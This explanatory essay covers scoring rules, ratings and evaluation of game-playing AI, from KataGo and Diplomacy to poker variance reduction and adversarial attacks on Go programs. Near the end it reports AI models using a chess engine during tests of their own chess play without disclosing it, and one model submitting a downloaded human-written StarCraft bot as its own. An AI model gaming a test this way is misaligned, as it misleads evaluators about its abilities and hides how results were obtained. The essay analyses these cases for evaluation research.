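The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board, x₀ is the margin KataGo predicts at the start of its search for a move, and c sets how much points matter. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent is steepest near x₀ and flattens on both sides, so a few likely points add to the payoff, but a small chance of a huge gain adds little.

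Suppose a safe move guarantees KataGo a win by 10.5 points, the margin it already expected. A bolder move would win by more but might lose by half a point. The table shows the largest risk of losing that is worth taking under each payoff, on a full-sized board with c = 0.4.

| Extra points from the bolder move | Only winning counts | KataGo's payoff | Only the margin counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 1.8% | 21% |
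| 100 | 0% | 14% | 90% |

Wu added this term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with handicaps, where a program that rates every move as winning or every move as losing is little help. KataGo still reached superhuman strength, although opponents trained to attack it have since beaten it.

The score also helped KataGo learn without changing its objective in play. During training, its neural network had to predict the final margin and which player would own each point on the board. Wu found that this made learning noticeably more efficient. A wrong prediction about one corner shows which part of the board the network misjudged, information that a loss alone does not provide.

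### Splitting a draw in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright. The surviving players can also agree to a draw, which experienced players often do after uniting to stop a leader. Scoring a draw requires a rule for dividing the points among the players.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* describes the two most common ways. Draw-size scoring gives every surviving player an equal share. Sum-of-squares scoring gives player i

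Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²),

where C is a player's number of centres. Under both rules, an outright winner takes everything.

Suppose the players agree to a draw with 17, 5, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1 centres. The squares of these counts add up to 352, and the leader's square is 289.

| Centres | Sum-of-squares | Draw-size |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.821 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.143 |
| 4 (two players) | 0.045 each | 0.143 each |
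| 2 | 0.011 | 0.143 |
| 1 (two players) | 0.003 each | 0.143 each |

The leader needs one more centre to win. Imagine that an attempt succeeds with probability p, and that failure costs the leader three centres, which go to the player who has five. The leader's share under sum-of-squares would then fall to 196/298, or about 0.66. Attacking is better than accepting the draw only if

p + 0.66(1 − p) > 0.82,

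so p must be at least about 48%. Under draw-size scoring, a failed attack still leaves the leader with a seventh, as long as everyone survives and the game ends in a draw. Any chance of success is then worth taking.

The scoring rule also affects whether the leader gains when small players are eliminated. If the player with five centres eliminates both one-centre players by taking their centres, the leader's share of a draw rises from 0.143 to 0.20 under draw-size scoring but falls from 0.82 to 0.77 under sum-of-squares. For a player with one centre, stopping the leader is worth 0.143 under draw-size scoring and only 0.003 under sum-of-squares. The leader may therefore have more reason to attack under draw-size scoring but meet more determined resistance.

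Most published AI agents have played for sum-of-squares. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) and *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) all used it. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) did too, except in games where a human host chose the rule. *Richelieu* (2024) used C-Diplo, a tournament system that gives 93 points for a win but only 37 to the leader in a draw. A leader with 17 centres has far more to gain from an attack under C-Diplo than under sum-of-squares.

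The choice of scoring rule affects what a published result means. The agent in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* played 116 anonymous online games against people and averaged a score of 26.6%, where an average player would get 14.3%. It won 16 games and drew 43. The wins account for only about half of its total score, and the rest came from draws, whose value depended on the scoring rule. The host of each game chose that rule, but the agent's neural network had learned to predict sum-of-squares scores, so in any game with draw-size scoring the agent was planning for the wrong payoff.

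Different measures can also rank agents differently. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model trained for Diplomacy against a group of earlier agents. The model came first on both sum-of-squares and outright wins, with Meta's Cicero second. But lower in the rankings, DNVI scored higher than DORA on sum-of-squares (6.6% to 5.7%), although DORA won slightly more games outright (4.7% to 4.3%).

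### A payoff rule written to reward cooperation

Under both common rules, the players divide a fixed total, so one player's gain is always somebody else's loss. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, wanted a game that tests cooperation, and they changed the payoff rule to get one. The map and the armies' moves stay the same. But the game lasts a fixed number of years, nobody wins outright, and each player tries to maximise

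total welfare = Σ over years of (supply centres − military units).

A player with five centres earns 5 points that year if it has no units, but nothing if it has five. If all players disarm, they can all score well, but others can easily take centres from a player with no units.

Mukobi and colleagues proved that peace can be stable in a simplified version of the game with six or more players. Each player takes one neutral centre, everyone disbands at the end of an agreed year, and the others jointly punish anyone who attacks. With one exception for the timing, no player gains by breaking this agreement alone. Disbanding earlier is better for everyone, but it requires players to be able to rearm and punish an attacker together.

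One simpler option was to pay each player the square root of its number of centres. Losing a centre would then hurt more than gaining one would help, so players might stop fighting. But they could keep the peace by leaving their armies in place, which takes less cooperation than agreeing to disband them.

The researchers then had language models from 2023 play both versions, with instructions for each. The models took far fewer centres from one another in Welfare Diplomacy. Copies of GPT-4 playing together claimed neutral centres, disbanded their units and did not rearm. They achieved the highest welfare of the models tested. Welfare was measured as a geometric mean, so one very poor result pulls the figure down. Several other models did no better than a player making random moves.

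High welfare among copies of one model does not prove that the model cooperates skilfully. Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that played peacefully until the others had mostly disarmed, switched to a program trained for conquest, and disarmed again near the end to collect points. A single exploiter could profit this way. The language models often failed to defend themselves and kept attributing peaceful motives to the attacker. They had learned to trust other players but not to deter them, and a welfare score from friendly games does not measure deterrence. The evidence is limited, with five games for each condition and fewer for the exploiters.

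### Barbados against Grenada

Organisers of human contests sometimes write a payoff rule that rewards something they never considered. On 27 January 1994, Barbados played Grenada in a qualifying match for the Caribbean Cup, a football tournament. Barbados needed to win by at least two goals to advance, because a smaller win would leave Grenada ahead on goal difference. Tied matches went to sudden-death extra time, where the winning goal counted as two.

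Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. At 2–1, Barbados would win the match but be eliminated from the tournament. With about three minutes left, its players deliberately scored an own goal to make it 2–2. If the score stayed level, the match would go to extra time, where a single goal would give Barbados the two-goal win it needed.

Grenada's players realised they could still go through by scoring at either end. A goal for them would win the match, and an own goal would mean losing by only one. Barbados spent the last minutes defending both goals. It then scored in extra time, and the match ended 4–2.

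The own goal was sound play, because Barbados was much more likely to win in extra time than to score again in three minutes against a team that only needed to defend. Anyone who judged its players by the running score would have counted the own goal as a mistake. The organisers presumably wanted to encourage attacking football, and the rule failed by that standard, but that was the fault of the people who wrote it and not of the players.

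### Whether strategy needs a win and a loss

The game designer Keith Burgun, in *Against score systems (and for success and failure)*, argues that designers of strategy games should abandon scores. He thinks a game whose only goal is a high score is a toy, because the player can never succeed or fail at it. In his view, strategy consists of sacrifices and investments that bring benefits later, and these make sense only with a definite target. Without one, players either invent a target or avoid every risk.

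He objects less to games such as Go and football, where the score decides a winner. Civilization's score victory belongs in this group too. But he believes scoring encourages designers to build games out of short, repeated loops, because players collect points again and again. He prefers goals such as capturing the king in chess or, if a game must have points, a target as low as 3 or 6.

Investment can be the best play even without a target, as the game with workshops shows. If there is no opponent and the player tries to earn as many points as possible on average, building twice is still the best opening. It averages 8.5 points, although a flood may ruin it. If the player instead loses with fewer than 6 points, building twice becomes a mistake, because the Builder's plan falls short one time in ten while the Hedger's reaches 6 with or without a flood. With a target of 9, building twice is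 right again, because no other plan can reach 9.

Burgun's point about loops is stronger. The CoastRunners agent found the kind of short cycle he describes, and a game that rewarded only finishing would not have rewarded it. But removing the points also removes frequent feedback that helps agents learn.

### Goals that players adopt for the sake of playing

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives scores a more favourable role, at least inside games. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), he separates a player's goal from the player's purpose. The goal is what the player tries to achieve under the rules, and the purpose is the reason for playing at all. Some people play because they value winning. Others, whom he calls striving players, temporarily adopt the wish to win so they can enjoy the struggle. In the party game Twister, for example, the fun comes from falling over, but only if everyone is really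 trying to stay up.

On this account, a person who plays wholeheartedly for points is playing as games are meant to be played. The goal can be narrow and arbitrary because the player will drop it when the game ends.

Nguyen worries about scores that people do not set aside. In *Value Capture* (2024), he describes people with values that are rich and hard to state, who enter a setting that offers a simple, usually numerical version of those values. They then base their decisions on the simple version instead. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count, even when rest would be healthier.

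A number can also improve on the judgement it replaces. People's unstated values are sometimes vague or self-serving, and a runner who starts counting steps may have been overestimating how much they exercised. Researchers who rely on their own impression of an AI player can favour a style they like, and may learn only from a record of wins that it loses. A score has corrected someone's values, rather than displaced them, if they would still endorse the change after thinking about it, and this cannot be determined from the score itself.

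Nguyen's distinction also fits AI players imperfectly. A person who plays for points has a purpose outside the game and can stop when the points no longer serve it. An agent trained from scratch on a score has no earlier values for the score to displace. The purpose belongs to its developers, who risk value capture if they wanted an agent that could race but become satisfied with one that collects points.

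## What a win rate or a rating leaves out

When the aim of a game is to win, developers can avoid many of the problems with points by counting wins instead. But a win rate comes from a limited number of games against particular opponents, and a lucky win, an opponent's forfeit and a well-played win all count the same.

### How many games it takes

Suppose a player really wins 55% of its games against an opponent, and a tournament organiser wants to establish that the two are not equal. Statisticians usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference between equal players and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Ignoring draws, the organiser needs about

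n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

games, where p is the better player's true win rate, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to those error rates. For p = 0.55, this gives about 780 games. A 70% player needs only 47, but a 51% player needs about 19,600, because halving a small advantage roughly quadruples the number of games.

Contests between language models can be much shorter. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess tournament on Kaggle's Game Arena in which 18 models each played 40 games against every other model. In 40 games, a player exactly as good as its opponent wins at least 22, or 55%, about a third of the time. Games against the other 16 models also help to rank a pair, but the top two still finished only 6.7 rating points apart, which corresponds to a win rate of about 51% for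 the higher-rated model. The 95% interval for that gap ran from −62 to +67, so either model could be the stronger.

Plomecka and colleagues replayed the tournament 200 times with a scheduler that stops pairing two models once their order seems settled. It used an average of 1,462 of the 6,120 recorded games. The same five models finished in the top five in every replay, but the original runner-up came first in 77.5% of them.

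On Game Arena's full set of ten games, the scheduler ran 147,015 matches between 39 models for $1.44 million, while playing every pair to the limit would have cost $3.81 million. Even so, the combined leaderboard can reliably separate first place from tenth but not tenth from eleventh, and only 11 of its 38 neighbouring pairs were statistically distinguishable.

### Taking luck out of poker

Poker needs especially long matches because the cards strongly influence the outcome of each hand. Evaluating Libratus, a superhuman program for two-player poker, took 20 days and four professionals competing for $200,000, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

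Evaluators can get more information from each hand by adjusting its result for luck. Burch and colleagues introduced the best-known method for this in *AIVAT* (2016). It starts with a rough estimate, u, of how many chips a player will win from each situation. Whenever a card comes, the evaluator compares the estimate after that card with the average estimate over all the cards that could have come, and subtracts the difference:

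adjusted result = chips won − Σ [ u(after the card) − average u over possible cards ].

Each bracket averages zero over many deals, so the adjustment favours no player even if u is inaccurate. A more accurate u removes more of the luck.

Suppose a player has bet everything and has an 80% chance of winning 100 chips and a 20% chance of losing 100. The bet is worth 60 chips on average. Let u wrongly put the situation at +70 after a good card and −50 after a bad one, an average of 46. The adjusted results are

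100 − (70 − 46) = 76 after a good card,

−100 − (−50 − 46) = −4 after a bad card.

Their average is still 0.8 × 76 − 0.2 × 4 = 60, but they are 80 chips apart instead of 200. With a perfect u, both would be 60.

AIVAT makes the same correction for random choices by players whose strategies the evaluator knows. It also averages over the other hands such a player might have held, since opponents who couldn't see the cards would have acted the same way. *AIVAT* reports that the method cut the standard deviation to about a third. The number of games needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so about a tenth as many are needed, and a 20-day match could be shortened to two days. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a similar reduction, 68%, over a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em. Researchers used methods of this family to evaluate the poker programs DeepStack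 and Pluribus.

The full method is hard to apply to language models, because the evaluator has to know how likely the model was to take the same action with each hand it could have held. Recent contests use a simpler technique. Game Arena's models play 100-hand sessions, then replay the same deals with the seats swapped, so each model gets the good cards once. *GENSTRAT*, the tournament of betting games, also pairs its deals. Some luck remains, because two models can play the same cards differently and reach different situations. Taking the pairing into account narrowed Game Arena's intervals for poker by only about 10%, and poker still used 72.5% of the budget.

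### Wins by forfeit

A player can also win because its opponent fails to make a legal move. In Game Arena's first event, a knockout chess tournament for eight language models, a model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts. As Pinhata (2025) reports in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, Kimi K2 lost all four of its games to OpenAI's o3 this way, none lasting more than eight moves. Kimi K2 played well while it followed known openings, but then made mistakes about the position or how pieces move. Only one of the four quarter-finals had more checkmates than forfeits.

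According to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*, o3 also won its semi-final and final 4–0. It won all twelve of its games, but four of those wins show little more than that o3 could play eight legal moves. For Google's official all-play-all ranking, Chessdom reports estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4, with more than 40 games per pair, but the extra games do not separate forfeits from wins on the board.

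Let f be the share of games that the opponent forfeits, and c the player's win rate in the games that reach a normal end. If the player itself never forfeits, its overall win rate is

W = f + (1 − f)c.

If an opponent forfeits half the games, a player who wins only half of the rest still has a 75% win rate (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5).

A single win rate mixes two different faults, losing track of the board and choosing bad plans. The first should matter to anyone who wants to use an agent, since playing legally is part of playing chess. Reporting f and c separately would be more informative. The completed games may not be typical, though, because long and complicated games give a model more chances to forfeit.

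When GENSTRAT's software cannot interpret a model's reply, it plays a random legal move instead. This happened in at most 0.33% of any model's moves. GENSTRAT also discards matches with time-outs. Both rules keep forfeits out of the ranking, but discarding time-outs may rank a model too high if it runs out of time mainly in difficult positions.

The result also depends on the harness, the software that describes the game to a model and reads its moves. When Game Arena re-tested eight models with an updated harness, their combined ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. The ratings of 15 models whose set-up had not changed moved by at most 27 points.

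Gemini 4 Carbon leads the combined leaderboard of November 2026 but comes last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, a children's game of drawing lines to complete squares. It used about 46,000 tokens, or pieces of text, per turn, more than twice as many as any other model. It may have forfeited games by running out of time or space before answering, or it may play the game badly. Plomecka and colleagues do not report forfeits, so it is unclear from the rating which explanation is right.

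### What a rating assumes

Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings both turn a difference between two players' ratings, R, into a predicted chance of winning:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)).

A player with a 100-point lead in rating has a 64% chance of winning, and a player with a 400-point lead has a 91% chance. The player who won 75% of games with the help of forfeits would lead by 191 points. Elo adjusts ratings after each game, which suits people whose strength changes. Bradley-Terry fits all the results together, choosing ratings so that each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which suits AI models that stay the same throughout a tournament.

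A player who loses every game has no finite Bradley-Terry rating, because a lower number always fits the results better. In *GAMEBENCH*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a lower overall rating across nine games than a player who chose moves at random. They attributed this to GPT-4 losing every match of Sea Battle and thought their method had lowered its rating too much for one game. Their tables suggest the cause was a different game, Air, Land, Sea, where GPT-4 scored nothing and had a rating of −7.38, while its ratings in most other games were between −3 and 1.

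Ratings also cannot represent a cycle. Suppose three rock-paper-scissors players never change their choice, and Rock, Paper and Scissors are named for what they play. Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock. Each wins half its games, so all three get the same rating, which predicts a 50% chance of winning every match when the true chance is always 0% or 100%. No other ratings would fix this, because rating Rock above Scissors and Scissors above Paper also puts Rock above Paper, even though Paper always beats Rock.

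Adding copies of one player makes this worse. In the table, every player meets every other equally often, and identical players draw.

| Copies of Scissors | Rock's rating | Scissors' rating | Paper's rating | Predicted chance that Rock beats Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | +92 | 0 | −92 | 74% |
| 5 | +252 | 0 | −252 | 95% |
| 10 | +384 | 0 | −384 | 99% |

When ten copies of Scissors are in the player pool, the rating system gives Rock a near-certain chance of beating Paper, although Rock always loses that match. The copies shift the ratings even though no player has changed how it plays. A developer who entered ten similar models in a tournament could unintentionally shift the other players' ratings in the same way.

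Plomecka and colleagues found a related effect in a simulation. They removed one model at a time from the leaderboard, then re-entered it using a scheduler that gave it more games against close rivals than the original tournament had. The top three models' ratings fell by 61 to 71 points. The leaderboard's usual 95% interval is only about 14 points wide, because it accounts for luck in the games played but not for a different choice of games.

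### Ratings that allow for cycles and copies

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed two remedies in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). One gives each player extra numbers besides the rating. In the simplest version, player i also has a pair (aᵢ, bᵢ), and the rating difference in the prediction becomes

Rᵢ − Rⱼ + k(aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ),

where k sets the strength of the effect. If the three pairs point in directions a third of a circle apart, the extra term favours each player over the next one round the circle, which is what rock-paper-scissors requires. The method predicts matches better but no longer puts the players in a single order.

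Their other remedy, Nash averaging, still gives each player a single rating but changes how much each opponent counts. The weights come from a game in which two people each pick a player from the pool, trying to beat the other's pick. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to pick each type a third of the time. Each player's rating is its average result against this mixture, so all three are rated equally. If the pool has ten copies of Scissors, they share one third between them, and the ratings stay the same.

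But Nash averaging can ignore real differences. In the game with workshops, the best choice is always the Builder, so only results against the Builder count. The Seller and the Hedger both average 0.1 against it, so they get the same rating, even though the Hedger beats the Seller every time.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot et al., 2023) applies voting methods, treating each game or task as a voter that ranks the players. Suppose three games rank three models A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. A beats B in two of the three games, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so voting can produce a cycle too. Some voting methods then give each model a one-third share of first place, and if someone adds a copy of A, the two copies divide A's share. Because votes record only the order, one disastrous game cannot drag down a model as it did GPT-4, but a narrow lead also counts as much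 as an overwhelming one.

Marris and colleagues extended these ideas in 2025 with *Deviation Ratings*, which do not change when copies are added, even in games with more than two players or partly shared interests. Kelly's Game Arena leaderboard for Werewolf, from January 2026, lists an "Equilibrium Rating" instead of Elo. Plomecka and colleagues, however, cite a 2026 comparison in which Elo was a reliable baseline, although a voting-based method did better on data from Atari games.

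The choice of method made little difference to Game Arena's own leaderboard. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the ten games, including average rank and average win rate. Each reversed the order of 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models, and at least four of the top five stayed the same. None of the six was designed to handle copies, so their agreement doesn't rule out that problem. The games may also overlap. Five of the ten are two-player board games with no hidden information, so a model that is good at them benefits five times.

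### Weaknesses that ordinary opponents do not find

A player can have an excellent record because nobody has yet tried the moves that beat it. Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling checked for this in *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games* (2021), using a version of Chinese checkers small enough to solve completely. In this version, whoever moves first always wins with perfect play. They trained an agent by having it play itself, and after 12 rounds of training the first player won every game.

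The researchers then had the trained agent move first and followed every possible reply at every turn. It won in only about 98% of these lines of play. The agent had seldom practised against poor or unusual replies, because once it had learned that the second player always loses, it had no basis for choosing between losing moves. If it always chooses the same move in the same position, an opponent who knows one of the lines it loses can repeat that line and win every game, despite the agent's 98% success rate over all lines.

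Exploitability, the measure from the first section, measures how a player does against that best opponent. Games against a perfect player do not reveal it. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfect player chooses each option at random a third of the time. Someone who always picks rock breaks even on average against that player but loses every game to an opponent who always picks paper.

The same caution applies to GENSTRAT, which had ten language models play 27 solved games against near-perfect strategies. The five strongest nearly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal. They rarely randomised as a perfect player would, which might have made them easy to exploit. So GENSTRAT also calculated how much a best reply could gain from the decisions it had observed. Against the top models, the gain was only about 0.06 chips per deal. This calculation assumed that the models played perfectly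 everywhere else, so the true figure could be higher. The hardest games were too large to solve, so they were not among the 27.

### How weak players beat KataGo

The Go program KataGo is the clearest example of hidden weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat it. Each program played many games against a fixed version of KataGo and learned only what worked against that version.

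Their early attack depended on the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. People then normally remove "dead" stones, which cannot escape capture, but under the Tromp-Taylor rules often used for computer play, every stone stays on the board. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour.

In a simplified example, KataGo has 40 stones around an area of 270 empty points, and the attacker holds a corner worth 36 points and has scattered 15 hopeless stones inside KataGo's area. Under ordinary human scoring, KataGo leads by 325 points to 36. If both players pass under Tromp-Taylor rules, the empty area counts for nobody because it touches both colours, and the attacker wins by 51 points to 40, before any compensation for moving second. KataGo could have captured the stray stones before passing.

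Go players objected that this was a trick with the rules and did not show that KataGo misunderstood Go. KataGo did lose under the rules of the match, but the loss revealed little about how it plays under the rules people normally use. The researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker.

The new attack exposed an error in how KataGo evaluates the board. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats its ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, and the attacker captures all of it. The loss would be severe under any scoring rules. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The method also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

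If a win counts as 1, two copies of KataGo each average 0.5 against one another. Replacing one copy with the attacker raises that side's average to at least 0.97, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5 for such a pair. KataGo's rating did not reflect this weakness. The attackers are poor players in general. They beat KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs can beat the attackers, as in rock, paper, scissors.

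KataGo's developers added positions with such rings to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: adding these positions, repeatedly training KataGo against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring attack. This suggests the training taught the programs to recognise particular examples without fully correcting the underlying error.

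A high rating still indicates strong play to someone who wants a practice partner, since few opponents will spend weeks looking for a flaw. But the rating can be badly misleading for a system that people have a reason to attack.

### A profile instead of a rank

Two players with the same rating can also be good at different things. In an earlier version of Game Arena's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost identical combined ratings, 247 and 243. The table shows their games against each other.

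| Game | Opus 5 won | Drawn | GPT-5.6 Sol won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action | 54 | 1 | 13 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Dark Hex (a board game with hidden moves) | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game (teams of two) | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Poker (100-hand sessions) | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| **Total** | **170** | **39** | **169** |

The totals are as close as the ratings, but anyone choosing a model for board games or for negotiation would want the separate rows.

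GENSTRAT was designed to produce this kind of profile. It generates two-player betting games by combining cards, rounds of betting, auctions, chances to look at an opponent's hand and other rules. The games are new, so models cannot have memorised how to play them. The researchers kept 2,000 of 12,351 generated games after automatic checks, then selected 50 that differed as much as possible from one another. Twelve language models played 40,412 matches.

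The researchers measured each game on five scales, using simulated players instead of language models:

- the number of different situations a player can face
- how much the best action depends on what happens later in the deal
- how much it depends on the opponent
- the value of taking one's own hidden cards into account
- the cost of small mistakes

For each model, they then fitted

strength in game g = β₀ + β₁z₁(g) + … + β₅z₅(g) + error,

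where z₁ to z₅ are the game's positions on the scales. The first number, β₀, is the model's average strength in chips per game, and the other five form its profile.

GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of +0.72, but its 95% interval, from 0.52 to 0.94, overlaps those of the next five models. The profiles show that the gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips per game in the third of games where later events mattered least, and 5.0 in the third where they mattered most. Gemma-4-31B, which was about average overall, gained 0.19 chips per game for each standard deviation on the hidden-card scale. But only 11 of the 60 profile numbers were statistically significant, so many apparent strengths and weaknesses may be noise.

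The single ranking predicted the order of models on ten newly generated games with a rank correlation of 0.96. On six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, the correlation was 0.95 when the researchers combined the results. A profile adds detail to a ranking like this but gives little reason to discard it.

Skill profiles can hide failures too. Game Arena's profile covers six skills: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, hidden information, social reasoning and language. Fifteen specialists rated how much each game depends on each skill, although only three of them knew Lines of Action or the Coin Game well enough to rate it. A model's score for a skill is the average of its results over all the games, weighted by those ratings. Gemini 4 Carbon is at or near the top on all six skills, despite coming last in Dots and Boxes, which the specialists rated as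 depending heavily on planning and spatial reasoning.

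## When the score cannot see how the result was obtained

Win rates, ratings and skill profiles all start from the results of games, and a result depends only on how a game ended. Write a whole game as a sequence of positions and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T. In a game that counts only wins, the result is

R = g(s_T),

where g is the payoff rule. The actions do not appear in the formula. In the game with workshops, the Seller could open the file where the computer stores the points and change its 5 to a 10. The program would then record a 10–9 win over the Builder, and an organiser who kept only the results would have no way to tell it from a win by good play.

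### Chess engines in tests of chess

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had language models play chess against Stockfish, a powerful open-source chess engine. Morris (2025) reported in *Sore loser* that some of the models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, used Stockfish itself to help them win.

In 2026, Dean Valentine ran a similar test on newer models. He told GPT-6 Astra that the test would evaluate its ability to play chess. Astra could access a chess engine, and it used the engine in 18 of 20 runs.

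Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated the test with the same instructions. In each run, Astra played one game as White and could not restart or take back moves. Only a win scored a point. The instructions listed Python and a chess library as available but did not mention the engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never disclosed its use in the final output.

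Hoang then changed "your ability" to "your own ability" and linked the phrase to a short definition of it as what someone can work out through their own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra read the definition at the start of all five runs, left the engine alone and lost every game.

Hoang tried 41 versions of the instructions, three times each, to find out how short the definition could be, then ran ten new games with each of the five most promising versions. The table adds a 95% interval for the true rate of engine use under each wording.

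| Wording | Runs with engine use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "Your ability" (Valentine) | 18 of 20 | 68–99% |
| "Your ability" (Hoang) | 20 of 20 | 83–100% |
| "Your own ability", with the full definition | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| "Your own reasoning", with no definition | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |
| Definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
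| Definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

Five runs are enough to show that the definition made a difference. If Astra had still been using the engine 90% of the time, the chance of five runs without it would have been 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But they are too few to estimate closely how large the difference was. If the true rate of engine use with the definition is q, the chance of five runs without it is (1 − q)⁵. That is 17% for q = 0.3 and 5% for q = 0.45, so Astra might still use the engine in almost half of its games.

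In the later runs, the three short definitions that mention reasoning produced no engine use in 30 games. If they all have the same true rate, it is probably below 12%. Hoang was right to run new games for them, because three games per wording would have been far too few. A wording that leads to engine use half the time has a one in eight chance of showing none in three games, so about five of 41 such wordings would show none by chance.

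The score in this test measured almost only whether Astra used the engine. With the engine, Astra won 19 of 20 games. It lost all five games under the full definition and nine of the ten under "your own reasoning", where it used the engine once. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that Astra plays chess better than the best programs under one wording and very badly under another.

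### Whether using the engine was cheating

People disagree about what to conclude about the model from these runs. On one view, anyone testing a player's chess ability obviously wants the player to choose the moves, so a model that lets an engine choose them is ignoring what it was plainly meant to do.

Hoang considers the instruction ambiguous. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so the model could plausibly take "your ability" to include whatever tools it finds in its environment. Hoang accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should pick its own moves, but argues that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking a rule.

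Part of the disagreement is about words. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as any unintended action that scores highly. By that definition, Astra gamed the test however it understood the instructions. Calling Astra a cheat adds a claim about what it understood, which can't be determined from the results.

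The definition experiment also leaves open whether Astra misread "your ability" or recognised what the tester wanted but treated anything not excluded as allowed. In either case, a definition that excluded the engine would stop Astra from using it, so both explanations predict the fall that Hoang found. The experiment does count against the more alarming possibility that Astra would use the engine whatever the instructions said.

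Astra's silence about the engine is weak evidence too. A player trying to hide the engine would not mention it, but neither would a player who thought that it was allowed and that nobody had asked about it. A better test would be to show Astra the original instructions in separate conversations and ask whether they allow an engine. If it usually said no, but still used the engine in nearly every game, the ambiguity of the instructions would be a poor excuse.

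Replying to Hoang, Brendan Long argues that a system that needs extremely precise wording is dangerous even if the right wording exists. A researcher running an experiment can try many phrasings and see which one works, but someone using the model for practical work has to know beforehand that it will do what they mean.

This objection is only partly fair to Hoang's results. The first definition worked immediately, and the long search was for a shorter one. But "your own knowledge" led to engine use in three of ten runs, and few people would have guessed it was a worse choice than "your own reasoning". Clear instructions may not be enough in other tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested earlier models in eight settings, most resembling office work or programming, and found that explicitly forbidding an exploit made it much less common but did not eliminate it.

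Removing the engine would be simpler than improving the wording, and it would make the score a valid measure of chess skill again. But the test would no longer show whether the model respects a limit that nobody has enforced.

### The borrowed StarCraft bot

A similar dispute arose in October 2026 at StarSkirmish, a contest in which language models write programs, or bots, to play *StarCraft: Brood War*, the 1998 expansion of the original StarCraft. In the benchmark that its creator, McPheeters (2026), describes in *StarSkirmish Bench*, each model has an hour to write a bot, which then plays against other models' bots and bots that people have written. If a model's bots have an average Elo rating of R, its score is

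score = 100 × [G(R) − G(R_weakest)] / [G(R_Stardust) − G(R_weakest)],

where G(R) is the average chance of beating twelve reference bots. The weakest of them scores 0, and Stardust, the strongest bot by a human programmer, scores 100. A model that handed in an exact copy of Stardust would therefore be expected to score about 100, since the formula contains nothing about who wrote the code.

*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) describes a live contest on 2 October in which bots by GPT-6 Astra and Claude played each other and Pluto, a human-written bot. After its bot had struggled all day, Astra downloaded Stardust, which Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen created in 2020, and entered it in place of its own bot.

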